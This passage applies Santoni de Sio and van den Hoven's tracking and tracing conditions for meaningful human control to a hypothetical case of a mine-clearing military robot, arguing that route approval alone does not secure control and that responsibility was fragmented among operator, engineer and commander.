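In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control, which can be assessed before anyone is harmed. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for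 its effects.

The robot in the hypothetical case failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a decisive reason to keep the soldier away from mines, but the software could not respond to that reason because it never received the mine locations, which were on the army's map. A robot that could plan a path only with a mine map from the past hour would have tracked that reason better, even if nobody approved its routes. By this standard, human approval of routes is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

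The tracing condition also failed, though less obviously, because each person had only part of the understanding it requires. The operator knew that she would have to answer for her approvals, but didn't know that the map could stop updating without warning. An engineer at the company knew about the map but had never imagined four robots per operator. The commander knew about neither problem.

The conditions are hard to apply precisely because no system responds to every relevant fact, and the theory doesn't specify how many it may miss. An army could also nominally satisfy tracing by having a colonel sign a statement that he understands the robot, but that would only make a more senior officer the crumple zone. The signature would mean more if the colonel first had to show, in an exercise with the connection cut, that he could tell when the map was out of date and had the power to ground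 the robots until someone corrected it.
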